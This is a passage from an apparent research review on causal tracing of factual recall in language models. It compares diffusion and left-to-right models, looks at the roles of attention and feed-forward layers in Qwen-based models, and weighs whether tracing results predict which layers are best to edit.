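Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, matched by probability to compare two types of model. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of masks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. They paired each diffusion model with a left-to-right model of similar size and the same number of layers: LLaDA 8B with Llama 3 8B, and Dream 7B with Qwen2.5 7B, whose parameters Dream's training started from.

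The researchers traced the same 1,209 facts that Saynova and colleagues had checked, keeping for each model only those it completed correctly. For the diffusion models, they added eight masks after the prompt and measured the target's probability at the first mask. In all four models, the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token had a strong effect, but the peak was lower in the diffusion models.

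Since a lower peak could simply reflect lower confidence, they sorted the facts into nine bins by the target's probability in the clean run. The table gives the share of the lost probability that restoration regained at the peak, for four of the bins:

| Clean target probability | Llama 3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78% | 14% | 77% | 35% |
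| 0.6 to 0.7 | 59% | 23% | 74% | 45% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

The diffusion model had the lower peak in every bin. LLaDA's peaks were 18% to 57% as high as Llama 3's, and Dream's were 41% to 72% as high as Qwen2.5's. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

The bins make it unlikely that confidence alone explains the gap, but they control only for the clean target probability. Each model's own completions determine which facts it contributes, so the two models in a pair may have different facts in the same bin. The bins also don't separate exact recall from cue-based answers. If LLaDA used cues more often than Llama 3, its average peak would be lower even if both models recalled facts in the same way. Some bins are also small, such as Llama 3's bin between 0.2 and 0.3, which has only 32 facts. A better comparison would use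 only facts that both models complete correctly with similar probabilities.

Llama 3 had a peak of 71% even on facts with a target probability between 0.1 and 0.2, so a low probability doesn't by itself remove the peak. That makes it less likely that low confidence fully explains why guesses, one of the PrISM classes, have no clear peak in GPT-2 XL. But Llama 3 is a different model, and Park and Jo left out facts with a probability below 0.1, where dividing by the total effect becomes unstable. Many guesses could fall in that range.

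### Qwen and other architectures

Qwen2.5 and Dream also had a smaller effect in the early attention layers at the subject's last token. Choe, Cho and colleagues had already reported this for Qwen-based models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), which compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families using 100 CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly.

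In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token had the expected large effect. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. The DeepSeek models in the comparison, which are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further, mostly resembled their original models. The pattern therefore seems to come from the original model's design or pretraining.

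Choe and colleagues conclude that attention contributes more than the feed-forward layers to recall in Qwen-based models. Another of their experiments points the other way. Like Meng and colleagues, they restored a state at the subject's last token while keeping attention or feed-forward output at its noised value, here only in the layer where that part's effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much this reduced the average indirect effect:

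| Model | Attention kept noised | Feed-forward kept noised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 84% |

By this measure, attention mattered least in the two models where restoring it had seemed very important. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can reach later layers by other routes when one attention layer is disabled.

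They then set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were similar in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing early attention greatly reduced this count in Qwen2.5 1.5B and its DeepSeek version. This supports a role for attention, but the count measures whether the predictions relate to the subject, not whether the model ranks the correct object first.

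The difference between the families remained when Choe and colleagues repeated the tracing with 100 single-token subjects, so attention merely combining the tokens of a long name doesn't explain it. The size of the feed-forward layers, the number of attention components and the vocabulary size didn't explain it either.

There were exceptions in other families, such as GPT-2 Large, where early attention also contributed. In Llama 3.2 3B, restoring attention showed no clear effect, but removing it caused a clear drop. DeepSeek's version of Qwen 7B gave inconsistent results. The evidence better supports an additional role for early attention in Qwen-based models than a move of recall from the feed-forward layers to attention. Choe and colleagues also selected facts only by correct completion, so some of the differences between models could come from different mixtures of recall and guessing.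 Tracing exact-recall facts chosen separately for each model would be a better test.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

One reason to locate a fact is to change it. ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues developed, alters the feed-forward parameters of one layer, which they chose using average tracing results. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing also predicts the best layer for each individual fact. They used the 652 known facts for GPT-J and tried to make the model give a false object instead of the true one, editing a different layer each time. If $p$ is the probability of the false object before the edit and $p'$ is its probability afterwards, the success of the edit is

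$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

An edit that raises the false object from 0.01 to 0.80 scores 0.80, and the maximum is 1.

Tracing was a poor guide to which layers to edit. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the indirect effect and the rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

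In that comparison, there was little variance left for tracing to explain. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so most edits worked regardless of layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, and tracing explained about a fiftieth of the rest.

Hase and colleagues' other experiments gave tracing more chances to help, using four editing methods and several goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success, and the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. One of the better results for tracing came from training the model to give the true object even when noise hid the subject, which closely resembles the tracing procedure. Still, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than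 using the tracing results to choose one. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset and for other measures of editing success.

The usual reply, which Hase and colleagues make themselves, is that locating and editing have different aims. Tracing is meant to find which internal states carry information about a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing is meant to change parameters so that the model gives another answer. An edit in one layer may override information that the model builds up in several others. So the weak correlation doesn't show that tracing finds the wrong states, and a successful edit doesn't confirm that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

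The location that tracing finds also depends on which part of the prompt the researcher damages. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) added noise to the relation words instead of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the average indirect effect was 2.23% at the relation's last token and at most 0.06% elsewhere. That token was also the last in the prompt, where a strong effect is expected anyway.

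Liu and colleagues argue that the relation matters for editing too. In the prompt "Marco Reus is a citizen of", a left-to-right model processes the footballer's name before the relation, so an edit at the end of the name can affect other facts about him. In their example, using ROME to make Reus a citizen of Britain also changed the model's answers about his wife and other relationships to ones associated with Britain. Their method instead edits a later layer at the relation's last token. It did over 30% better than earlier methods at preserving unrelated facts about the subject, and stayed competitive on the usual measures.

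Park and Jo found that how well tracing predicts the best layers to edit varies between the diffusion models. The rank correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing had identified. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by testing them.
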